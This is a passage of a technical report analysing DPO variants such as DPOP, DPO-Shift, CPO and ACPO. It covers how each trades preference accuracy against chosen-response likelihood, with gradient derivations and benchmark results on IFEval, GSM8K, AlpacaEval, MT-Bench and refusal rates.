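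CPO's guarantee concerns order. If $\gamma$ is large enough, the best policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. Yang and colleagues consider this essential because, as the first section noted, they find DPO and RLHF equivalent if and only if RLHF's best policy ranks the chosen response first. In symbols, the condition is

$$\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} > -\frac{R_w - R_l}{\beta}$$

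for every pair. They estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$.

The "only if" part of the proof doesn't support that conclusion. It starts with a pair that violates the condition and shows that raising the chosen response's probability slightly above RLHF's optimum lowers the DPO loss. This step doesn't depend on the violation. With a single label per pair, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the same argument would also rule out equivalence for pairs that satisfy the condition. If the data contain the raters' true vote shares, DPO's best margin equals $R_w - R_l$ whether or not the pair satisfies the condition. The mismatch comes from treating every label as certain, whichever response the reference model prefers.

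The condition still identifies pairs that DPO may leave in the wrong order, and CPO seems to help with them. Yang and colleagues created poor reference models by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the remaining pairs for preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, CPO had length-controlled win rates of 24% to 28%, compared with 15% to 17% for DPO. Win rates don't measure whether the chosen responses stayed likely.

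### E-CPOC and the difference from DPOP

Yang and colleagues also propose a version with a hard constraint, E-CPOC, which requires $\delta_\pi \geq \gamma$ for every pair. Solving that problem exactly would require the true rewards. They avoid this by assuming the worst case, in which the chosen response is barely better than the rejected one. The resulting loss subtracts $\beta\Phi$ inside the log-sigmoid, with

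$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(1 + e^{\tau(\gamma - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})}\big) \approx \max(0,\, \gamma - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the approximation closer. The scale is now sensible because $\Phi$ depends on log-probabilities. When the reference model's gap is below $\gamma$, its log-probabilities cancel and the loss becomes roughly $-\log\sigma(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \gamma))$. The model has to beat a fixed target instead of the reference model's own gap.

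A pair from the first section shows how E-CPOC differs from DPOP. The reference model gave the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −90 and −60, and training changed them to −94 and −80. E-CPOC with $\gamma = 1$ gives a margin of $0.1 \times (-14 - 1) = -1.5$ and treats the pair as wrong because the rejected response is still more likely. If training lowers the rejected response to −95 and leaves the chosen one at −94, the pair meets the constraint, even though the chosen response is below its reference level. DPOP penalizes any value below −90 for the chosen response but doesn't require that response to be more likely than the rejected one.

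Yang and colleagues didn't test E-CPOC, but they tested a simpler baseline that raises any negative $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ to zero before applying DPO. E-CPOC becomes this baseline when $\tau$ is very large and $\gamma$ approaches zero. The baseline's length-controlled win rate was 24%, compared with 34% for CPO. A larger $\gamma$ might do better, but the closest available evidence isn't encouraging.

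### C2-DPO's constraint on the pair

Asadi and colleagues constrain the pair's probabilities directly. Their method, which they first called C-3DPO and later C2-DPO, chooses an increasing or decreasing function $\varphi$ and requires

$$\varphi(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)) = \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)) + \varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x))$$

The right-hand side is fixed, so one response can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. The DPO loss determines which one becomes more likely. Asadi and colleagues prove that if a policy satisfies the constraint and reaches a positive target margin, the chosen response is more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one is less likely.

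With $\varphi = \log$, the constraint is $r_w + r_l = 0$. A margin of 1.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ then requires log-ratios of +8 and −8, whereas in DPO, −4 and −20 would also satisfy it. In practice, the method adds the absolute or squared deviation from the constraint to the DPO loss as a penalty. This penalty is outside the log-sigmoid, so it still applies when the margin is large.

The logarithmic constraint can conflict with the requirement that probabilities sum to no more than 1. If the reference probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, their product has to stay at 0.04, so the probability of the rejected response can't fall below about 0.042. Any one pair has more room if the responses are long. But for pairs sampled from the reference model, the average of $r_w + r_l$ is negative once the model has changed at all, so with enough data the constraint would work against any learning. A soft penalty allows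 a compromise that depends on its weight.

### Another method called DPOP

The unrelated DPOP that Sun published in June 2026 is short for Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization. It penalizes a third response, $y_g$, which the reference model produces by choosing the most likely token at every position. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda_{\text{pen}}\, w\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}(y_g), \qquad w = \max\big(0,\; \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

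in the version that performed best, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ grows with the average log-probability per token of $y_g$. Training treats $w$ as a constant, so the penalty sends no gradient through the chosen or rejected response.

Unlike Pal and colleagues' penalty, Sun's starts when the chosen response becomes less likely than the rejected one. It therefore does nothing for a chosen response that has lost most of its probability but is still more likely than the rejected one. It could also lower the chosen response's probability if $y_g$ is similar enough to that response for their gradients to overlap. Sun leaves open how to tell a harmful $y_g$ from an acceptable one.

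It matters which method a reported "DPOP" score refers to, because gains from Sun's method aren't evidence for DPO-Positive. On AlpacaEval 2, Sun's method raised the length-controlled win rate from 42% with DPO to 46% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 67% to 78% for Gemma-2-9B-it.

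## The trade-off between preference accuracy and likelihood

For a given length of parameter step, a DPO step along $g_w - g_l$ widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities the fastest. A method that turns the step towards the chosen response, as DPOP does, therefore widens the gap less with a step of the same length. The size of the reduction depends on how much the gradients overlap, how often the correction applies and how long training lasts. Calculations below without a cited source follow from the published formulas.

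### One step on one pair

Take a pair whose DPOP penalty is active, and suppose that DPO and DPOP have the same sigmoid factor, so that $C$ is equal in both. Compared with DPO, DPOP adds

$$\lambda C\,\|g_w\|^2 \quad \text{to the chosen response's log-probability}$$

$$\lambda C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big) \quad \text{to the gap}$$

The penalty's contribution to the chosen response's likelihood is never negative. Its contribution to the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is negative exactly when $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$, which is also when DPO alone would lower the chosen response's likelihood. If DPO alone would raise that likelihood, the penalty also widens the gap, and there is no trade-off.

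The two conditions match because a dot product is symmetric. The penalty adds a step along $g_w$, which changes the gap by $g_w \cdot (g_w - g_l)$. A DPO step along $g_w - g_l$ changes the chosen response's log-probability by the same dot product. With an equal sigmoid factor, DPOP therefore changes the gap by DPO's change in the gap plus $\lambda$ times DPO's change in the chosen log-probability.

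The gradients $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.5, 1)$ from the earlier examples show how the cost grows with $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −0.50 C | −1.75 C | +1.25 C |
| 0.8 | +0.30 C | −0.55 C | +0.85 C |
| 2.5 | +2.00 C | +2.00 C | 0 |
| 5 | +4.50 C | +5.75 C | −1.25 C |

At $\lambda = 0.8$, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as developers want. Whenever DPO would make the chosen response less likely, some value of $\lambda$ produces this result for a single pair, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Yuan and colleagues derive a similar rule for margin-based losses in general. Both responses move the right way if the chosen gradient's weight is $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ times the rejected gradient's. That ratio is about 1.8 here, which corresponds to $\lambda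 = 0.8$. They also point out that a larger weight on the chosen gradient makes it harder to lower the rejected response's likelihood, which is why that likelihood rises at $\lambda = 5$. DPOP uses one $\lambda$ for every pair, so it can't match each pair's ratio.

### When a larger sigmoid factor makes up the loss

In practice, an active penalty also raises the sigmoid factor, to about 3.6 times DPO's for the worked pair. For that pair, DPOP still widens the gap at least as fast as DPO unless the penalty would reduce the gap's growth by more than 72% at equal sigmoid factors.

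Suppose this pair's gradients are $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (1.1, 1.5)$. If both methods had the same factor, DPO would widen the gap by $2.26C$ and DPOP with $\lambda = 5$ would widen it by $1.76C$. With the actual factors, DPOP widens it about 2.8 times as fast as DPO. If $g_l = (1.5, 1)$ instead, DPOP narrows the gap, and a larger factor narrows it faster.

This compensation is also weak when the chosen response's likelihood has fallen only slightly. The ratio of the two factors can't exceed $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, this limit is 7.4 for a chosen log-ratio of −4, but only 1.05 for a log-ratio of −0.1.

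### The cost near the reference level

Many chosen responses may spend most of training near the reference level, where this compensation is negligible. In the earlier example of a response that settles there, with $g_l = (1.5, 1)$ and $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is active in about one step in ten. The gap shrinks by $1.25C$ in that step and grows by $1.25C$ in each of the other nine, so over ten steps it grows by $9 \times 1.25C - 1.25C = 10C$, compared with $12.5C$ under DPO. Holding the chosen response at its reference level therefore reduces the gap's growth by 20%.

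The gap grows at the same average rate at $\lambda = 2.5$, with the penalty active in one step in five and the gap growing by $5C$ over five steps. A larger $\lambda$ makes each correction stronger but less frequent. On average, the penalty gives the chosen gradient just enough extra weight to cancel DPO's downward pressure, so increasing $\lambda$ further doesn't slow the gap's growth any more for this pair.

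*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) aims for a similar balance in image generators. It scales down the rejected sample's gradient so that a small step doesn't increase the loss on the chosen sample. This guarantee is only first-order, so a larger step can still increase that loss if the loss surface curves sharply. DPOP also depends on small steps to keep the response near the reference level, but it doesn't need to compare the two gradients.

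A 20% slower rate matters less late in training. In the one-step analysis of *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the gap's growth is proportional to the sigmoid factor, so growth slows as the margin rises and a slower method falls behind by less than its rate suggests. If the gradients stay fixed, reaching a margin $m$ takes a number of steps proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. When DPO reaches a margin of 3, a pair whose gap grows at 80% of DPO's rate has reached 2.77. This is only a rough guide because gradients change during training.

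Preference accuracy is also unaffected by changes in the margin that don't cross zero. On a training pair, a DPOP loss below its starting value of 0.69 guarantees that the implicit rewards rank the responses correctly, because the penalty can only reduce the margin inside the sigmoid. DPOP can therefore misrank only those training pairs whose loss is at or above 0.69. There is no such guarantee for held-out pairs.

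### DPO-Shift's theorem

The clearest published account of the trade-off concerns DPO-Shift and its weight $f$ on the rejected reward. Yang and colleagues compare one DPO-Shift step with one DPO step from the same parameters. They track the average log-probability of the chosen responses and a smoothed version of preference accuracy, which replaces each right-or-wrong result with a logistic function of the margin. DPO-Shift changes these two quantities, relative to DPO, by $(1-f)u_1$ and $(1-f)u_2$, where

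$$u_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[c\; g_w \cdot g_l\big], \qquad u_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[c'\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)\big]$$

and $c$ and $c'$ are positive weights that vary between pairs.

The formulas follow from the direction of the step. A DPO-Shift step moves the parameters along $g_w - f g_l$, which is DPO's direction plus $(1-f)g_l$. Compared with DPO, this extra term makes the rejected response more likely, and the chosen response too if the inner product $g_w^\top g_l$ is positive. It also narrows the gap between them unless $g_w^\top g_l$ is at least $\|g_l\|^2$.

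The proof assumes the same sigmoid factor for both methods, as does the one-step comparison for DPOP. This assumption is exact at the start of training, when all rewards are zero, and remains approximately true for $f$ near 1. For the worked pair, the factor is 0.17 under DPO, 0.18 at $f = 0.95$ and 0.35 at $f = 0.5$. The formulas also leave out the effects of other pairs in the batch, because they combine each response's gradient only with its partner's.

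### Measured signs on UltraFeedback

Yang and colleagues measured the gradient terms on the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. The average $u_1$ was $4.84 \times 10^8$ and the average $u_2$ was $-4.28 \times 10^9$. The likelihood term was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. They write in an appendix that the margin term was positive for 81.7% of pairs, but this appears to be an error because it contradicts the main text and the negative average.

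Whenever the margin term is positive, the likelihood term must be positive too. The two percentages therefore divide the pairs into three groups:

| Share of pairs | Overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ | Chosen likelihood, compared with DPO | Margin, compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.1% | between 0 and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | higher | smaller |
| 18.3% | above $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | higher | larger |
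| 28.6% | negative | lower | smaller |

Only about half of the pairs show a trade-off. For more than a quarter, DPO-Shift does worse than DPO on both measures in this first step. In those pairs, the gradients of the two responses point in partly opposite directions, so DPO's push against the rejected response also makes the chosen one more likely. DPO-Shift weakens that push and loses some of the increase.

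DPOP avoids this loss. Its extra term would improve both measures on a pair with negative overlap, and would trade one for the other only if the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. At most 71.4% of these pairs could meet that condition, since the overlap must be positive. Yang and colleagues don't report the actual share.

### Varying the weight on the rejected reward

To test the theorem over a full training run, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraFeedback and Capybara for one epoch. They tried fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and from 0.96 to 0.99. As $f$ decreased, held-out chosen responses became more likely and preference accuracy fell. At 0.9 and 0.95, accuracy was almost the same as under DPO. Even at 0.99, the chosen responses were visibly more likely than under DPO, with nearly the same accuracy.

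DPO-Shift's loss helps explain why accuracy falls at low values of $f$. Suppose both responses become more likely, with rewards of 0.6 for the chosen one and 0.8 for the rejected one. The implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, but with $f = 0.5$ the weighted margin is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the loss is below its starting value. DPOP's loss can't fall below its starting value unless the pair is ranked correctly. With $f = 0.95$, DPO-Shift's weighted margin turns negative once the rejected reward exceeds a positive chosen reward by more than about 5%.

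Yang and colleagues also changed $f$ steadily during training. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 gave a better balance than fixing it at 0.75. But $f$ averages 0.875 over that schedule, so a fixed value near 0.875 would be a fairer comparison.

When the weight was raised above 1, to $f = 1.05$, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text. If both rewards fall by the same amount $x$, the weighted margin rises by $0.05x$, so the model can lower the loss by making both responses less likely. Yang and colleagues suggest that $f > 1$ might suit individual pairs with negative overlap, where their theorem predicts gains on both measures, but they haven't tested this.

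They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set. It was 4.5 for DPO-Shift at $f = 0.95$ and 19.0 for DPO, so a typical token in a chosen response was about 4.2 times as likely under DPO-Shift. This is strong evidence that a small change in $f$ can preserve likelihood on unseen data, but it isn't independent evidence of better answers, because perplexity on chosen responses measures the same likelihood that DPO-Shift protects.

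### MT-Bench scores

MT-Bench is a test in which a language model, here GPT-4o, scores answers out of 10. Yang and colleagues report these scores after training on UltraFeedback:

| Weight $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.55 | 6.269 | 6.369 |
| 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| 0.65 | 6.314 | 6.494 |
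| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.75 | 6.444 | 6.700 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.85 | 6.644 | 6.775 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| rising from 0.75 to 1 | 6.588 | 6.775 |
| rising from 0.85 to 1 | 6.425 | 6.806 |
| rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.519 | 7.044 |
| falling from 1 to 0.75 | 6.613 | 6.742 |
| falling from 1 to 0.85 | 6.481 | 6.906 |
| falling from 1 to 0.95 | 6.606 | 6.944 |

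A low $f$ seems to hurt, since every fixed value of 0.75 or less did worse than DPO on both models. The evidence for values near 1 is weaker. Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on Llama, but only three did on Qwen, and none of those three had a fixed weight. On Llama, moving from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the score by 0.29, more than the best setting's advantage over DPO, so differences this small may be noise.

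Yang and colleagues also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare answers from DPO-Shift and DPO. DPO-Shift won consistently when $f$ was close to 1. But the prompt included the chosen response from the dataset as a reference, with instructions to consider which answer was closer to it in meaning. This setup favors a method designed to keep chosen responses likely.

This sweep does not directly measure how much preference accuracy DPOP loses. While the penalty is active, $\lambda = 5$ corresponds to $f \approx 0.17$, far below the tested range, but the penalty applies only to pairs whose chosen response has fallen below its reference likelihood. In the example where the chosen response settles at its reference level, the average step has the same direction as DPO-Shift with $f \approx 0.67$, for any $\lambda$ above 0.5. A dataset with less overlap would have an average weight closer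 to 1.

### ACPO's higher chosen reward without a smaller margin

In March 2026, *ACPO* reported a higher chosen reward than DPO with no loss of margin. The method, Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, resembles DPO-Shift but recalculates the weight for each batch. In terms of this report's $f$, the weight is

$$\hat f = \frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{r_l}$$

where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the responses' lengths in tokens and $\delta = 0.1$. In the experiments, ACPO kept the result between 0.3 and 0.95. It also treated the weight as a constant when calculating the gradient.

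The term $\delta(|y_w| + |y_l|)$ is a target margin. When the rejected reward is negative and the margin is below the target, the formula's weight is above 1, and ACPO cuts it to 0.95. Once the margin passes the target, the weight shrinks, so training pushes down the rejected response's likelihood less strongly. For two 100-token responses, the target is 20. If the chosen reward is 5 and the rejected reward is −25, the margin is 30 and the weight is $(5 - 20)/(-25) = 0.6$.

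The ACPO experiments used InternVL3, a family of vision-language models, and about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the final rewards for the 14-billion-parameter model were approximately:

| Method | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2 | −25 | 27 |
| ACPO | +10 | −20 | 30 |

In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ raised the chosen reward about half as much as ACPO did, and its margin also ended near 27. ACPO's margin overtook the other methods' margins only after about 2,500 steps.

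According to *ACPO*, the weight stops the rejected response from falling too far in likelihood and pulling the chosen one down with it. For long responses, this mechanism seems to start too late to matter much. At a weighted margin of 20, the sigmoid factor is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so the pair's own gradient has almost vanished before the weight begins to shrink. The mechanism could work for short answers, such as those to the multiple-choice questions in the data, because their targets are much lower.

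The formula's lower limit on the weight may also help early in training. If the rejected reward is positive and the chosen reward is below the target, the weight would be negative, so ACPO raises it to 0.3. ACPO then pushes the chosen response up more strongly than it pushes the rejected one down, which could produce an early gain that later training preserves. An ablation that fixes the weight at 1 can't separate this effect from that of the later relaxation.

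### Why the two findings are compatible

ACPO's results are consistent with the DPO-Shift theorem because the theorem compares single steps from the same parameters, while ACPO compares models after thousands of steps, when their parameters and gradients differ. A method that widens the margin more slowly at first can catch up as DPO's sigmoid factor shrinks, or benefit from gradients that overlap less.

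The results agree at $f = 0.95$, the only setting they share. Yang and colleagues found that this weight had little effect on preference accuracy, and in ACPO's experiments, DPO-Shift with this weight showed no visible loss of margin. Accuracy fell steeply in Yang and colleagues' sweep only at much lower weights. ACPO allows weights as low as 0.3, but not throughout training.

*ACPO* also reports margins instead of preference accuracy, and an average margin is a poor measure of how many pairs a model ranks correctly. Two pairs with margins of 55 and −1 have an average margin of 27 but an accuracy of only 50%, while two pairs with margins of 1 have an accuracy of 100%. If every pair had a margin of 27, the Bradley-Terry probability of the wrong choice would be about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, and raising the margins to 30 would have no practical effect on the ranking.

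The two goals may also conflict less on this data. DPO left the average chosen reward at +2, above the reference level, so the average chosen response didn't need DPOP's penalty. ACPO raised that reward further, which DPOP isn't designed to do. A fair comparison would measure accuracy and chosen likelihood for ACPO and DPOP on the same held-out pairs.

### How far either measure predicts useful behavior

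A larger margin can accompany worse reasoning. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models with many values of $\beta$. For LLaMA-2-7B, the DPO margin had a correlation of −0.91 with performance on logic tests, so a developer who chose the model with the largest margin could have chosen one with among the lowest scores. This correlation compares runs with different values of $\beta$, so it doesn't show that growth in the margin during a single run makes reasoning worse.

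*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for agents that use software tools and found that the sign of the chosen reward was a better guide for selecting a checkpoint than the margin or preference accuracy. This supports keeping the chosen response likely in a setting where that response is a correct action, though 16 configurations are too few to establish a general rule.

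Keeping chosen responses likely isn't sufficient to preserve accuracy, however. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with length-normalized DPO and a likelihood term. The chosen responses' average log-probability per token stayed within 0.08 of the reference level, and more than 96% of the margin came from rejected responses becoming less likely. Yet accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on a task that involved choosing one of five labels.

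The preference data contained no examples of that task, and the correct labels lost an average of 1.47 in log-probability per token. So the likelihood term kept the training responses likely but didn't stop correct answers elsewhere from becoming less likely. Yuan didn't run the same training without the term, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the term reduced the drop or contributed to it.

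*AlphaPO* (2025) argues that some displacement can be useful but too much is harmful, so it adjusts the shape of SimPO's reward to control how far likelihoods fall. It also cites evidence that a high chosen likelihood combined with a large margin can lead to over-optimization, in which the margin improves but the model generalizes worse. Developers therefore can't assume that the best model has the highest chosen likelihood or the largest margin.

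### No published sweep of DPOP's penalty weight

No published study appears to vary DPOP's $\lambda$ and report both preference accuracy and chosen likelihood. Several papers measure part of the trade-off at a single setting. In their 2024 work on gradient entanglement, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries and found that DPOP consistently raised the chosen responses' log-probabilities, but they don't report its preference accuracy. Gopalan and colleagues measured ranking at $\lambda = 1$ but not chosen likelihoods. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares 20 DPO variants, including DPOP, by accuracy on mathematics problems.

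Two other sweeps also use the symbol $\lambda$ and are easy to mistake for the missing one. Cho and colleagues vary the mixture weight in Bounded-DPO, which this report calls $\mu$. Sun varies the penalty weight in the unrelated method called DPOP.

A sweep of DPOP's $\lambda$ would test whether the loss in preference accuracy levels off as $\lambda$ grows. If most chosen responses whose likelihood has fallen settle near the reference level, accuracy should change little once $\lambda$ is large enough to hold them there. If interactions between pairs have the larger effect, increasing $\lambda$ could keep reducing accuracy, as lowering $f$ does in DPO-Shift. Researchers would also need to state whether $\beta$ multiplies the penalty, since it doesn't in Yuan and colleagues' version of the formula.

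## How the methods perform on tasks

Keeping chosen responses likely has helped models on some tasks and hurt them on others. In small models, DPOP scored slightly higher than DPO on mathematics and on following precise instructions. In one comparison of chat answers, it scored far lower than DPO. Preventing displacement mattered most in safety training, where changing the data was the most effective remedy. That experiment didn't test DPOP.

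### Instructions and mathematics

Cho and colleagues compared four losses on two benchmarks, IFEval and GSM8K. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems.

Qwen2.5 models were first fine-tuned on the chosen responses, and each loss was then applied. Training for IFEval used 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for up to three epochs. Training for GSM8K used 220,000 pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems, for one epoch. DPOP used $\lambda = 5$, the likelihood term used $\alpha = 1$ and Bounded-DPO used $\mu = 0.5$. Each IFEval total below is the mean of four accuracy measures. The last column comes from the separate 100-epoch run on 1% of UltraFeedback.

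| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model | KL divergence from the reference after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | 177 |

These gaps are small when counted in problems or prompts. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, DPOP solved 383 and DPO solved 362. Under IFEval's more lenient scoring rule, the small DPOP model followed every instruction in 116 prompts, compared with 110 for DPO. At 7B the two methods tied at 379 prompts, and DPOP was two prompts ahead under the strict rule. DPOP's IFEval total at 7B was lower only because it followed slightly fewer individual instructions.

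DPOP scores 1.6 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 1.8 points if we treat the two models' answers as independent. The true standard error may be smaller because both models answer the same questions, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so we can't tell how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

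They also reported each method at its best learning rate and number of epochs. Picking the best of several noisy results raises every method's score, and a lucky run can change their ranking. Bounded-DPO may also have had an advantage because the tests supporting $\mu = 0.5$ used the same two benchmarks, whereas DPOP kept its original $\lambda$. Still, Bounded-DPO came first in all three comparisons and beat DPO at every value of $\mu$ they tried. The evidence for DPOP is weaker because it beat DPO in only two of the three comparisons.

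For the 0.5B model on IFEval, the lower a method's divergence from the reference model, the higher it scored. Four methods would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and the pattern didn't hold at 7B, where DPOP came last. A higher likelihood for the chosen responses didn't guarantee a better score either. DPO+NLL raised that likelihood the most in the 100-epoch run, but it solved fewer GSM8K problems than plain DPO.

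With the 0.5B model, the four methods' running times on each dataset differed by no more than two minutes, so training time isn't a reason to choose one over another.

### Repeated runs on GSM8K

Li compared 20 preference losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with five runs for each loss. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and each loss used its published default settings. DPOP came second, with an average accuracy of 53.6% (standard deviation across runs: 1.8 points), compared with 49.8% (2.3 points) for DPO.

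A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Li doesn't count it as significant, because testing 19 alternatives against DPO makes some false positives likely. The corrected threshold is 0.26%, and with five runs that varied this much, DPOP would have needed a lead of nearly 6 points to meet it. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains and recommends plain DPO. That conclusion seems too strong for DPOP, because the test can miss a 4-point improvement.

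Other methods that help keep the chosen response likely also did better than DPO on average. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term, scored 53.9%. Cal-DPO scored 52.2%, and Contrastive Preference Optimization, which adds a likelihood term to a preference loss, scored 51.4%. SimPO, which has no such term, scored 38.2%. This pattern suggests that maintaining the likelihood of correct solutions helps in mathematics, although these methods also differ from DPO in other ways.

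Much of the gain may come from simple imitation. In a related comparison at the same model size, supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's correct solutions reached 54.4%, slightly above DPOP.

Two problems make the five-run result less certain. First, Li's list describes DPOP only as "preference-weighted optimization", which is a poor description of DPO-Positive, and the paper gives no formula. The method can't be Sun's, which appeared three months later, but only the released code could confirm that it is Pal and colleagues'. Second, Li found a bug that made many runs ignore their random seeds. For 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, yet every method's accuracy varied between runs, so it is unclear what the standard deviations measure.

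The ranking may also change with model size. In Li's main comparison, which didn't include DPOP, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. DPOP also lost its small lead at 7 billion in Cho and colleagues' results, so gains in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

Gopalan and colleagues tested DPOP on larger models, but they scored existing pairs of responses instead of the models' own answers, so their results can't settle this.

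### Refusing unsafe requests

Displacement is easier to judge in safety training than in general chat because an answer either refuses an unsafe request or complies with it. Razin and colleagues started with two models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt they took from SORRY-Bench. They used a judge model to label the answers as refusing or complying, and treated refusals as better. If both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

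Training on these pairs with DPO made the models refuse less often, even though its only aim was to make them refuse. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another, much like in the earlier experiment with "No" and "Never". The chosen refusals became less likely, and the models began to comply with some requests they had originally refused in both answers. Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with two refusals, and when they trained only on the pairs with two compliant answers.

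They then tried three remedies:

- adding a likelihood term for the chosen response
- replacing the pairs with human-labeled answers from a varied set of models
- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similar the two responses' hidden embeddings are

The likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers refused or both complied. Keeping up to 15% of the data worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more was kept. Developers who use this filter therefore have to discard most of their data, at least when a model generates pairs as similar as these.

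Razin and colleagues cite the DPOP paper as one source for the likelihood term, but they didn't test DPOP's own penalty. That penalty could help for the same reason the term did. Refusals share a lot of wording, so raising the probability of one tends to raise the probability of others.

When both responses in a pair are refusals, DPOP could keep the chosen one at its reference probability and the model's refusal rate could still fall. The refusal rate is the total probability of all refusals. A model can refuse in thousands of ways, and any particular wording may have a probability of one in a million or less. The rejected refusal and many similar ones could therefore lose probability to compliant answers while the chosen one held steady. Removing pairs with two refusals avoids this problem because training no longer lowers the probability of one refusal in favor of another.

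### Chat answers

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* compares several remedies for displacement on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 open-ended questions. Its experiments started from a fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B model and used the UltraFeedback data. GPT-4.1 judged each model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

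| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPOP | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES score | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES score | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

All the earlier remedies scored below plain DPO. DPOP's raw win rate was lower than the starting model's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly higher, so shorter answers may explain part of the drop in raw win rate. The gap between DPO and DPOP is too large to come from the choice of questions, since the standard error of DPO's raw win rate is only 1.3 points.

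The training settings could explain some of the gap. SimPO's developers released the DPO model, whereas the paper's team trained the models for the other remedies. The team doesn't report DPOP's $\lambda$, and a poor choice of $\lambda$ or learning rate could have hurt it. The result is strong evidence that this DPOP model wrote worse chat answers than this DPO model, but weaker evidence that DPOP is worse than DPO in general.

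Remedies for displacement may also do badly on this data because the chosen responses appear to be poor examples to imitate, even though they appear better than the rejected ones for this model and judge. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's chosen responses alone reduced the length-controlled win rate from 3.73% to 0.27%. DPO can train the model on the difference between chosen and rejected responses while making both less likely, but keeping the chosen responses likely limits how far a method can do this. DPO-Shift's MT-Bench scores are consistent with this explanation, because they fell when the method put much less weight on the rejected response.

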